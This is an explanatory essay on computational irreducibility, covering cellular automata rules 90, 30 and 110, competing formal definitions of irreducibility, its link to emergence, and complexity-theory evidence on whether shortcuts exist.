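# Computational irreducibility and replacing abstractions with brute-force simulation

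## Cellular automata, shortcuts and step-by-step simulation

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s. An idealised planet in orbit is not irreducible, because a formula gives its position on any date. An astronomer can therefore calculate where it will be in a thousand years without simulating the years between. Other processes seem to have no such shortcut, and the only known way to learn what they do is to compute each step from the one before.

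A shortcut is a method that gets a process's outcome with much less computation than running the process. Faster hardware is not a shortcut, as MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* points out. Doubling a chip's speed halves the waiting time but doesn't change the number of steps. Brute-force simulation computes a process step by step, at the finest level in the model. Irreducibility is a different obstacle to prediction from the one chaos theory made famous, which is that a forecaster needs the complete starting state as well as the rules. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that irreducibility remains even for a forecaster who has both, because the forecaster must still compute the outcome.

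### Rules 90 and 30

The standard examples are cellular automata: rows or grids of cells in which one fixed rule sets each cell's next value from the current values around it. In the elementary cellular automata the cells lie in a single row and have two colours, white (0) and black (1). A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two nearest neighbours. Three cells can take eight combinations of colours and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Write the eight outputs in order, from the one for 111 down to the one for 000, read them as a binary number, and the result is the rule's number. Many of the 256 are mirror images or colour-swapped copies of each other, and MathWorld's *Elementary Cellular Automaton* counts 88 that really differ. Three of them matter here:

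| Left, centre, right now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre next, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre next, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre next, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 90 a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black when exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from one black cell on a white row, the two rules give these first rows:

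| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

After a few hundred steps, rule 90 produces a pattern of nested triangles, while rule 30 produces a triangle whose interior looks mostly random.

The rule 90 pattern has a formula, and its derivation is short. "Exactly one of the two" is the same as adding modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours modulo 2. Pascal's triangle grows by the same recipe, with each entry the sum of the two above it, and Wolfram gives the rule 90 pattern as exactly Pascal's triangle with odd entries black and even entries white. Put differently, the cell at position x after t steps records whether an odd or an even number of paths lead there from the starting cell in t moves, each one place left or right. Every such path has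 (t + x)/2 moves to the right. Hence

cell(t, x) = C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2,

where C(t, n) is the number of ways of choosing n things out of t. If t + x is odd, or if x is more than t places from the start, no path arrives and the cell is white.

When t is a million, the middle binomial coefficients have about 300,000 digits each, but we can tell whether they are odd without computing them. C(t, n) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where n has a 1. In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the start, n is 524,288, or 1 followed by nineteen 0s in binary. Its single 1 is in a place where t also has a 1, so the cell is black. Two places further right, n is 524,289, whose last binary digit is a 1 where t has a 0, so the cell is white. The number of black cells in a row is 2 raised to the number of 1s in t, so this row of about two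 million cells contains 2⁷ = 128 black ones. Each of these results requires checking only twenty binary digits, while filling in the pattern row by row down to the same place takes about a trillion cell updates.

Nobody knows a comparable formula for rule 30, and the derivation above fails for it because the rule includes a product. Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, write rule 30 as left + centre + right + (centre × right), modulo 2. Without the product, the pattern from several black cells would be the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns from each. With the product, this is no longer true even after one step. One black cell gives 111, and two copies of 111, offset by one cell, add up to 1001 modulo 2, but two adjacent black cells give 1101.

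The product rules out only one way of finding a formula. Rule 250, under which a cell becomes black when either neighbour is black, is not a sum modulo 2 either, yet from one black cell it produces a checkerboard, which a simple formula describes. Researchers are still looking for a formula for rule 30. The general method in *Fast Simulation* reduces the n² updates of a row-by-row run by a factor of only about log n. According to MathWorld's *Rule 30*, Wolfram offered a $10,000 prize in 2019 for each of three questions about the rule's centre column. One concerns the computation needed to determine the column. Another, whether the column ever becomes repetitive, is still listed in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems.

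### Rule 110 and universality

A system is universal if it can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting state. An ordinary computer is a familiar example, since its hardware stays fixed while different programs make it do different jobs. In a cellular automaton, the starting row acts as the program. Two universal systems can emulate each other, meaning that a run of one can reproduce, in coded form, every step of a run of the other.

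*Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorts one-dimensional automata into four classes by their behaviour. Automata in the first class settle into a fixed state, those in the second repeat, and those in the third, such as rule 30, are chaotic. In the fourth class, small localised structures move and collide, and Wolfram thought these automata "probably capable of universal computation". By 1985 he suspected that rule 110 was one of them. In 1989 Kristian Lindgren and Mats Nordahl built a universal nearest-neighbour automaton with seven colours, whose rule table has 7³ = 343 entries, compared with eight for rule 110. Wolfram returned to rule 110 in 1991 and left the details to an assistant, Matthew Cook, who published the proof that it is universal in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

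Cook showed that rule 110 can emulate a cyclic tag system, a simple machine that works on a string of binary digits. At each step the machine deletes the first digit, and if that digit was a 1, it adds the next block from a repeating list to the end of the string. Cyclic tag systems are universal, so rule 110 is too. The construction needs a starting row with one pattern of cells repeating forever to the left and another repeating forever to the right. Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule can carry out every computation from a finite starting pattern.

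Rule 110 is universal even though its table has only eight entries. This surprised people because the universal systems they knew, computers and programming languages, were all elaborate. Wolfram concluded that universality is probably very easy to reach. This is a reasonable suspicion, but rule 110 supports only part of it. Wolfram had chosen the rule as the leading candidate because of its behavior, so its universality proves that very simple universal rules exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

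### Why a universal system has no general shortcut

A prediction is itself a computation that some physical machine has to perform. Wolfram (1985) argued from this in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that a physicist can predict a physical system's outcome before the system reaches it only by using more sophisticated computations than the system does. He expected universal computers to be as powerful as any physically realisable system, at least if space holds only a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate. If so, no predictor can be more sophisticated than a system that is itself a universal computer, and one must either simulate such a system or watch it.

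The same paper compares the time needed to predict a cell's state with the length of the question. Asking about a cell after t steps requires writing down t, which takes about log t digits. For simple rules, finding the answer takes little longer than reading those digits, but for a universal automaton it takes an explicit simulation of about t steps, which is exponentially longer.

Wolfram's core argument in the 2002 book is that a universal system can emulate any system, including one meant to outrun it by predicting its behavior in fewer steps. Any system that systematically outran the universal system would therefore have to be able to outrun itself.

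Suppose, for example, that a predictor always needs only the square root of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps for a run of 1,000,000. The universal system can emulate this predictor, taking ten of its own steps for each of the predictor's, and so reach the million-step outcome in 10,000 steps. Those 10,000 steps are also a run of the universal system, so the predictor can get their outcome in 100 steps, which the universal system can emulate in 1,000. Repeating this shrinks the count towards 100, however long the original computation was. A hundred steps are too few even to read a long input, so no such predictor can exist.

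The contradiction depends on the universal system emulating the predictor with little overhead. If emulating 1,000 steps of the predictor takes the universal system 1,000,000 steps, the first round gains nothing and the argument fails. Wolfram's 1985 paper allows universal computers to differ in the resources they use by a polynomial factor, which permits this squaring. The argument therefore excludes only shortcuts larger than the emulation overhead, which is one reason the subject needs formal definitions. It also concerns the universal system over all its starting states, so particular ones can still be trivial to predict. Under rule 110, for example, an all-white row stays white forever.

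A system need not be universal to be irreducible. Wolfram remarked in 1985 that a system may be unable to perform some computations and still have no shortcut for those it does perform. He therefore "expected" most class-3 automata to be irreducible, whether or not they are universal, but he did not prove it. The argument from universal computers does not apply to rule 30, because no one has proved that rule 30 is universal.

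In 2002 Wolfram filled this gap with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost all processes that are not obviously simple are "computations of equivalent sophistication". The Principle claims that no process exceeds a certain level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process that does not look simple reaches that level. The second claim extends the argument from universal computers to rule 30, and from there to fluids or weather. If it is true, the complicated look of rule 30 is enough to conclude that the rule is as sophisticated as any machine that might be used to predict it. Wolfram concludes that behaviour that is neither repetitive nor nested will almost always be irreducible.

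The Principle is a conjecture, and Wolfram's own side treats it as one. When Alex Smith proved that a very small Turing machine is universal, Wolfram Science's page on *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* announced the proof as new evidence for the Principle. Notes on a talk by Wolfram, on Joho the Blog (2003), list ways it could turn out false. For instance, rule 30 might not be universal, or complicated patterns might contain some regularity other than repetition and nesting. Proving the Principle would first require exact definitions of "sophistication" and "obviously simple". *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical essay, grants that stating the Principle only in words does not disqualify it, since the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any definite procedure, is also stated only in words. But the thesis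 has somewhat better support, because decades of attempts to define "definite procedure" all arrived at the same class of functions, and the Principle's "almost all" has no comparable record.

### Pockets of reducibility and abstractions

Some questions about an irreducible process still have quick answers. Wolfram allowed for this at the end of his 1985 paper, and later called such questions pockets of reducibility. A trivial example is that any cell of the rule 30 pattern more than t places from the start is white after t steps, because black can spread by only one place per step. Under rule 110, one can jump ahead a limited number of steps when a row contains just a few well-separated moving structures.

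Some shortcuts are harder to find, such as one for the right-hand edge of rule 30. Each row ends in an unbroken run of black cells, and the lengths of these runs begin 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6; the next seven repeat the first seven, and the sixteenth is 7. Rowland proved in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006) that this sequence is nested. The cells near that edge evolve without any influence from the interior, and each entry depends only on how many times 2 divides its place in the list. For example, the millionth row is reached after 999,999 steps, but its run can be found by simulating only the first 64 rows. Two divides both 1,000,000 and 64 six times, and the 64th entry is 15, so the millionth row ends in exactly fifteen black cells. The result does not help with the centre column.

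Many useful pockets of reducibility involve describing the system differently. An abstraction is a description that drops detail and keeps what is needed to answer some range of questions. Gas pressure is an everyday example. A litre of air at room temperature contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording the position and motion of each takes six numbers. Pressure, volume and temperature leave out this molecular detail, but they are enough to work out that halving the air's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. They are not enough to predict where a given molecule will be a second later.

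The formula for rule 90 is a shortcut but not an abstraction, because it discards no detail and gives the colour of every cell. Some abstractions provide no shortcut, since it is easy to define averages that nobody can predict without going back to the details. Pressure is valuable because it is an abstraction that also provides a shortcut. It discards nearly all the detail, and what remains follows a simple law of its own.

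People use pressure partly because they cannot track 10²² molecules. That limit depends on the predictor's resources, which change. For any system that makes predictions, whether a person, a simulation program or a trained network, we therefore need to ask whether more compute would let it do without abstractions where no shortcut exists. We also need to ask whether humans use the concepts it would keep.

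## Defining irreducibility so that it can be tested

Nobody can prove or refute the statement that rule 30 has no shortcut until it is made more specific. It must say which output the method has to predict, whether the whole row, one cell, or a statistic such as the number of black cells. It must also say how precise the answer has to be, which starting states the method must handle, and on what machine we measure the computing resources it uses.

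### The four choices for rule 30

Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a row of 2n + 1 cells at step n. Running the rule to that step takes about n² updates, and writing the row takes about 2n operations, so no method can produce the whole row more than about n/2 times faster than running the rule. A method for the centre cell alone could in principle give a far larger speedup, because its output is a single digit. Rowland's result already provides a fast method for another output, the run of black cells at the right-hand edge.

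When the output is a number, whether it can be predicted without simulation can depend on the precision required. Suppose that fair coin tosses set the colours of the starting row. Rule 30 adds the left neighbour, modulo 2, to a value that depends only on the cell itself and its right neighbour. The left neighbour is a fair toss independent of both, so the new cell is as likely to be black as white. Each new cell also depends on one toss that doesn't affect any new cell to its right, so the new cells are independent of one another. The new row is therefore also a row of fair coin tosses, and so is every later one. After a million steps, a stretch of a million cells will contain 500,000 black cells, give or take 1,000, about 95% of the time. This forecast requires no simulation, but as far as anyone knows, finding the exact count for a particular starting row does.

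For some starting states, even the exact row is easy to compute. If the starting row repeats every ten cells, every later row does too, and only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rows exist. The automaton must therefore repeat a row within 1,024 steps, and from then on it cycles. To find the row at step 1,000,000, one can run the rule until the first repeat, then divide the number of remaining steps by the cycle length. The remainder gives the row's position in the cycle.

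In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) count the moves of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one place at a time. A machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the old row and the new one, and by their formula it takes about 5.3 billion moves to compute 1,000 rows of rule 30. A machine with two tapes reads from one and writes on the other, which takes about a million moves. The second tape reduces the number of moves by a factor of about 5,000 without requiring any new knowledge of rule 30.

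### Why the obvious definition fails

Almost no process would be irreducible under the obvious definition, which requires that no method reach step n in fewer steps than the process takes. In a two-colour nearest-neighbour automaton, for example, the colours of four adjacent cells after four steps depend only on the starting colours of those cells and the four on each side. One can work out all 2¹² = 4,096 cases in advance and store them in a table, and each look-up then replaces sixteen updates. With blocks of ten cells and ten steps, a look-up replaces a hundred updates, though the table has over a billion entries.

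The same trick works for Turing machines in general. According to the linear speed-up theorem, if a machine takes T(n) steps, then for any positive ε, some other machine does the same job in εT(n) + n steps. A workable definition must therefore ignore constant factors. Big-O notation does this. For example, O(n²) means at most some fixed multiple of n² once n is large.

Cleverer encodings can speed up a computation by more than a constant factor. Natal and Al-saadi's method composes the rule with itself more times as n grows, so its speedup of about log n has no upper limit. Checking whether a string of length l is a palindrome takes a number of steps proportional to l² on a Turing machine with one tape and to l on a machine with two. Adding more tapes never saves more than this square root, which limits how much the choice of machine matters, but a definition still has to specify the machine.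 How the problem is written down also matters. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) cites an experiment in which Reisinger and colleagues rewrote a game with predictable rules in an equivalent form that appears irreducible.

For any single answer d, the fastest program is "print d", as Zwirn and Delahaye point out. Irreducibility can therefore only be a property of a whole series of answers, which one program must produce for every n. The definition also should not require a competing program to pass through exactly the same states as the process. A program could compute the negative image of every rule 30 row and swap the colours back at the end. It would save no work, even though it would never write down an actual row before the last one.

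Zwirn and Delahaye also tried to measure irreducibility from the output alone, using either the length of the shortest program that prints it or that program's running time. Both measures fail for the centre cell of rule 30 because its value is either 0 or 1, and a trivial program can print that value however much computation was needed to find it.

### Machines that enumerate

Their solution compares the paths that computations take. Let f(n) be the outcome at step n, for instance row n of rule 30. In the form that Zwirn gave it in 2013, the definition has four parts:

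1. An enumerating machine for f computes f(n) from n and, on the way, writes out f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1), in order.
2. An efficient enumerating machine is one that no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor. For the rows of rule 30, it takes about n² steps.
3. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out other data, r(1) to r(n), from which a fixed helper program recovers f(1) to f(n). The helper must be quick. For f(n) it may take at most a constant multiple of T(n)/n steps, where T(n) is the time that the fastest machine of any kind needs to compute f(n).
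4. The function f is irreducible if every machine that computes it works through such an approximation.

The negative-image program is an approximation if rule 30 has no shortcut. T(n)/n is then about n, which gives the helper enough time to swap the colours of 2n + 1 cells. For rule 90, a formula gives row n in about n steps, so the helper may take only a constant number of steps, which is too few to write a row. Rule 90 therefore has no approximation and is not irreducible.

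The definition implies that an irreducible function has no shortcut. By part 4, any machine that computes f produces the data r(1), r(2) and so on. If we pause the machine after each of these and let the helper write out the matching value of f before resuming, we get an enumerating machine. Zwirn shows that the pauses lengthen the run by at most a constant factor. Since no enumerating machine is faster than the efficient one by more than a constant factor, the original machine cannot be either.

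In the 2011 version, the helper's time had to become negligible compared with the average time per row. This was too strict, because writing a row of rule 30 takes about that long. Zwirn's later paper relaxed the limit and separated functions that are irreducible at every n ("strongly" irreducible) from those that are irreducible at infinitely many n. The weaker notion includes a function that alternates between hard values and a constant 1. The paper also introduced computational analogy. Two functions are computationally analogous if a quick program converts each into the other, and in that case either both are irreducible or neither is. Rule 30 and its colour-swapped copy, rule 135, are computationally analogous if the copy starts from one white cell on a black row.

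The definition assumes that a fastest machine exists, up to a constant factor, but Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some artificial problems every program can be replaced by a much faster one. Zwirn excludes these problems. A more serious difficulty is that neither paper proves any function irreducible, and the 2013 paper calls finding such a proof an open problem.

The list of candidates in the 2011 paper begins with 2ⁿ written in base 10, which should not be there under the definition itself. Getting from 2 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 999 doublings, but repeated squaring needs only nine squarings and five doublings, and it skips most of the powers in between. With a fast multiplication method, the running time grows only slightly faster than n, whereas writing out all the powers up to 2ⁿ takes a number of digits proportional to n². Zwirn made a similar point about 3ⁿ in 2013. Rule 30 and rule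 110 are better candidates.

### Undecidability and step counts

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld adopt a much looser definition "for lack of a better choice". They call a system irreducible if no finite computation can predict its behaviour as time goes to infinity. This makes irreducibility equivalent to undecidability, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer the question in finite time. Rule 110 satisfies the definition because it is universal, so it can run any program, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

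A question about what a system does by a fixed time is always decidable, however, because one can run the system up to that time. So this definition has no bearing on whether anyone can find the millionth row of rule 30 with little computation. It also counts some systems with enormous shortcuts as irreducible. For example, a universal computer could carry out its k-th step at time 2ᵏ and wait in between. Finding its state at time one billion would take only 29 steps of computation, yet whether it ever halts would still be undecidable.

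*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (Gorard, 2023) goes to the other extreme and counts exact steps. A Turing machine's computation of f(i) for one fixed input i is reducible if another machine can compute f(i) in fewer steps. Gorard then restates this in category theory, which studies objects and arrows that can be joined end to end. Here the objects are states of the machine and the arrows are computations that lead from one state to another. If one computation needs at least n steps and the next at least m, their combination is irreducible when it needs at least n + m. The map from computations to step counts is then a functor, meaning that it preserves the joining of arrows. The framework also covers branching computations, which the other two definitions do not.

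A definition of irreducibility that refers to "another machine" needs a rule about which machines are allowed, such as Zwirn and Delahaye's requirement that one machine handle every n. Without such a rule, the other machine can have the answer for a fixed input built in and print it, so nearly every long computation is reducible. If no other machine is allowed and we count steps only on the original, step counts are always additive and every computation is irreducible.

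Three cases separate the definitions:

| Case | Zwirn | Israeli and Goldenfeld | Gorard, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row n of rule 30 from one black cell | Candidate, no proof | Reducible: running the rule settles it | Reducible: a machine can store the row |
| The universal computer that waits | Reducible | Irreducible | Reducible |
| Printing n black cells, one per step | Reducible: no need to print the shorter rows first | Reducible | Irreducible: nothing prints n cells in fewer steps |

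Zwirn's definition is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by "no shortcut", and it is also the hardest to apply.

### Unpredictability and emergence

Philosophers took an interest in irreducibility because it seemed to explain emergence, in which a whole has features that nobody would expect from its parts. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau called a feature weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but one can derive it only by simulating them. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes the idea as applying "computational derivability" to physical systems. The position of a pendulum is not weakly emergent, because a cosine formula gives it at any time. The position of the ball in a pinball machine might be. Bedau appealed to irreducibility to rule out anyone ever finding a formula for the ball, so that its emergence would be a fact about the machine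 rather than about our ignorance.

In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) objects that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. He considers several possible meanings of irreducibility and finds a gap in each. If it means undecidability, it rules out a single algorithm that works in every case, but not a collection of algorithms that each work in many cases. If it means that no method has a lower order of growth, it guarantees nothing about any finite time. He illustrates this with two programs that count dividing bacteria. One adds the new bacteria one at a time and needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. The other is wasteful, and although its running time grows only in proportion to n, it is slower until about the tenth generation. Under any of these meanings, irreducibility concerns exact answers, and approximate ones may take little computation.

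Real predictions are never exact, certain or unlimited in range, so Tabatabaei Ghomi poses a dilemma for Bedau. If "unpredictable" means unpredictable to a perfect standard, then every natural phenomenon is unpredictable and the concept of emergence no longer distinguishes anything. If it means unpredictable to an ordinary standard, then irreducibility does not show that a phenomenon is unpredictable. Bedau later suggested that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by the amount of simulation needed, but conceded that this amount may depend on the formal system used for the derivation, which is the same problem as the choice of machine.

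The point about precision is correct, and the coin-toss rows of rule 30 illustrate it, since the number of black cells is predictable to within 1,000 even if the exact row is not. The point about finite time is also correct, because a claim about large n sets no limit at any particular n unless someone supplies the constants. But it matters less than it seems to, because a constant-factor speedup is the kind of gain a faster chip provides, and few people would call that prediction.

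The argument also doesn't show that good approximate forecasts exist. Tabatabaei Ghomi grades forecasts with the Brier score, which on his scale runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident and always wrong ones. Giving every centre cell of rule 30 a 50% chance of being black scores 0.5, and no known quick method does noticeably better. His evidence from coarse descriptions is also mixed. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's reduction of rule 110 to the trivial rule 0. This reduction predicts only that a certain five-cell pattern, which rule 110 can never produce, will not reappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial, though they also found more informative reductions of other rules.

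Bedau's defenders can avoid both horns of the dilemma by claiming that there is no shortcut to answering some ordinary question, such as whether the ball will leave on the left, with 60% accuracy. They would need to argue for this separately, since the irreducibility of the ball's exact path does not imply it. Emergence would then be relative to the question but not to the observer, because whether a question has a shortcut does not depend on who asks it. This position concedes a good deal to Tabatabaei Ghomi but keeps the valuable part of Bedau's idea.

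Zwirn's *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still holds that irreducibility accounts for emergence without reference to any observer. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) takes the opposite view, attributing irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables, with the gas law as its example. That goes too far, because the gas law doesn't make questions about single molecules any easier.

### A checklist for "it must be simulated"

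1. What is the output: the full state, one part of it, or a statistic?
2. How precise must the answer be, and how often must it be right?
3. Does the claim cover every starting state, most of them, or just one?
4. On what machine does the claim count the cost, and how large a saving would refute it?
5. Is the support a proof, a conjecture, or a search that found nothing?

*Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) argues that anyone who could predict generation 10,000 of Conway's Game of Life, a universal cellular automaton on a grid, from generation 1 could solve the halting problem, so the only way to reach generation 10,000 is to compute every generation before it. The claim specifies its output clearly, but the argument doesn't support it. The halting problem has no time limit, whereas generation 10,000 can always be reached by simulating no more than 10,000 steps.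 Undecidability therefore doesn't establish whether fewer steps would be enough. The claim also doesn't specify a starting state, and some are easy to predict. A glider, a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four generations, will be 2,500 cells further along its diagonal after 10,000 generations.

*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) makes a more definite claim. The Collatz process halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. The preprint conjectures that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell, from the starting number m alone, whether the halvings will outweigh the triplings within f(m) rounds, where f is any computable function that grows more slowly than m. This conjecture specifies an output, a range of starting numbers and a bound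 on running time, which makes it definite enough to check, and it is false as written. If f(m) is the number of digits of m, then for a 100-digit number a program only has to run 100 rounds on numbers of at most about 150 digits, which is well within polynomial time. A repaired version would need an f that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits.

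## Checking whether a process really has no shortcut

The best support for a claim that a process must be simulated is a proof that no shortcut exists, but such proofs are rare. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) recounts how complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have struggled to prove that problems are hard. The next best support is a proof that relies on an unproved assumption. Many claims, including those about rule 30, are supported only by a failed search for a shortcut.

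### A proof about all programs

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which says that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but no program solves them in n^2.7 steps. The core of the proof fits in a few lines.

Consider this question: given a program, an input and a number t, will the program answer "yes" within t steps? We can settle it by running the program for t steps. Suppose someone claims to have a predictor that always settles it in t^0.9 steps, which would be about 126 million steps for a run of a billion. We can then write a program D that makes the predictor wrong:

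1. D takes the text of some program as its input. Call the length of this text n.
2. D runs the predictor on the question of whether that program, given its own text as input, answers "yes" within n³ steps.
3. D gives the opposite answer to the predictor's.

The predictor takes (n³)^0.9 = n^2.7 steps, so D finishes within n³ steps once n is large enough. We can make D's own text as long as we like by adding comments. When we run D on its own text, there are two cases. If the prediction is that D will output "yes" within n³ steps, D outputs "no". If the prediction is that it won't, D outputs "yes" within n³ steps. The predictor is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

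The same argument works for any exponent below 1. It also confirms, at least for programs in general, Wolfram's 1985 claim that the time needed to answer a question grows exponentially with the question's length.

The theorem is unconditional, but it only rules out a predictor that works for every program. It doesn't identify an ordinary program that is hard to predict, since D was built around the predictor to defeat it. As far as anyone knows, Rule 30 started from one black cell doesn't run anybody's predictor. Researchers can sometimes transfer the result to a more natural problem by showing that the problem can encode any program. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did this in 1981 for chess on an n × n board, proving that deciding which side can force a win takes exponential time. But the transfer requires a programmable system, and the conclusion again covers its starting states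 as a whole rather than any particular one.

### Rule 110 on many processors

For rule 110, there is a weaker kind of evidence from parallel computing. It uses two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in time polynomial in the logarithm of that length. Adding a million numbers is a typical task for many processors. One processor needs 999,999 additions in a row, but half a million processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

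Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Complexity theorists have long believed that some problems in P are inherently serial, and so not in NC, but they haven't been able to prove it. The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If even one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be, and the two classes would be equal.

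Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. Matthew Cook's universality proof wasn't enough to show this, because it relied on tag systems that ran exponentially slower than the Turing machines they emulated. Neary and Woods reduced the slowdown to polynomial. So unless P = NC, no reasonable number of processors can find a cell's colour after t steps in, say, (log t)² rounds, or about 400 rounds for a million steps.

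This leaves room for considerable speedup. With one processor per cell, rule 110 already takes t rounds instead of roughly t² separate updates. A method that took √t rounds would need only 1,000 rounds for a million steps, and it wouldn't contradict Neary and Woods. Their result is also about the hardest starting rows, and it concerns the number of rounds, not the total work. Nobody has proved the same for rule 30. Rule 90 is in NC because each cell is the sum, modulo 2, of starting cells that the formula picks out, and many processors can add them in pairs.

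### The rule 30 prizes

The three questions for which Wolfram offered prizes in 2019 concern the column directly below the starting cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in it, on average?
3. Does computing its nth cell require computational effort at least proportional to n?

Wolfram does not appear to have paid any of the three prizes. The numerical evidence suggests that the answer to the first two questions is yes. Among the first billion cells, for example, Wolfram counted about 25,000 more black ones than half, a surplus that would be unremarkable in a billion coin tosses.

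In 1986 Erica Jen proved a result close to the first question, that two adjacent columns of rule 30 cannot both become periodic. Under rule 30 we can work backwards from a cell's new colour to its left neighbour by undoing the addition modulo 2, so two adjacent columns determine the column to their left. That column and the one to its right then determine the next, and so on. If both original columns repeated every p steps from step T onwards, every column to their left would too. A column more than T + p places to the left of the start stays white throughout steps T to T + p, so it would have to stay white forever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches that column. The argument needs two columns, so it leaves the prize question open.

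A "yes" to Wolfram's third question would not prove irreducibility. The answer could still be "yes" if some method took n^1.5 steps instead of n², a shortcut that would cut the number of steps at the millionth row by a factor of a thousand.

The value of a failed search depends on what it has ruled out. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search where researchers could measure this. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no round trip was shorter than 855,528 units, so his route could be shortened by at most 69 units. In May 2004 they proved that it was the shortest, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor. Rule 30 has no comparable lower bound. As far as anyone has proved, finding the nth centre cell might take little longer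 than reading the digits of n.

### Shortcuts that turned up later

The product in rule 30's formula blocks the derivation that works for rule 90, but products don't always prevent a fast method. Cristopher Moore's *Predicting Nonlinear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* (1998) shows a family of automata that can be predicted quickly even though their formulas contain products.

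For example, an automaton can have two binary digits, a and b, in each cell, with all sums taken modulo 2. The new a is the sum of the neighbours' a's, as in rule 90. The new b is the sum of the neighbours' b's plus the product of the neighbours' a's. Because of the product, we can't find the pattern from two starting cells by adding the patterns from each one. But the a's don't depend on the b's, so we can find every a from the rule 90 formula without running the automaton. We then know every product, and each one enters the b pattern at a known place and spreads according to rule 90. One b after 1,000 steps is a sum of about 500,000 such contributions. Many processors can calculate them all at once and add them in pairs, which takes about 20 rounds of addition instead of 1,000 steps.

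Moore showed that a wide class of nonlinear automata splits into layers like this, and that parallel machines can predict them t steps ahead in a number of rounds that grows no faster than (log t)². He applied the method to the moving defects in rule 18, another of the 256 elementary rules. In my two-digit example, the method doesn't reduce the total work, so it isn't a shortcut on a single processor.

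This treatment has not worked for Rule 30 so far. Its product involves the same pattern that the rule is computing, so there is no separate layer to work out first.

Primality testing is a more famous case. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), researchers had known since the mid-1970s that the problem was in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur proved that it was also in P, but not until 2002. The proof was less surprising than the delay suggests, because fast randomised tests had existed for decades and gave researchers reason to suspect that a fast guaranteed method might exist too. Nobody has a comparable reason to suspect that rule 30 has a shortcut.

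### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT set a puzzle called LCS35, designed to take about 35 years to solve however many computers people used. Starting with 2, the solver squares the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, doing this 79,685,186,856,218 times in all. The final remainder unlocks a message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors hardly help. In setting the length of the puzzle, Rivest assumed chips would become about 13 times faster by 2012 and perhaps another five times faster by 2034.

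Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, announced the solution in April 2019, after running the squarings on an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years, at roughly 720,000 squarings a second. A separate team using a specially configured chip finished the following month, after about two months of computing. Neither had a shortcut, so both did all 80 trillion squarings, but each squaring took less time than Rivest had planned for.

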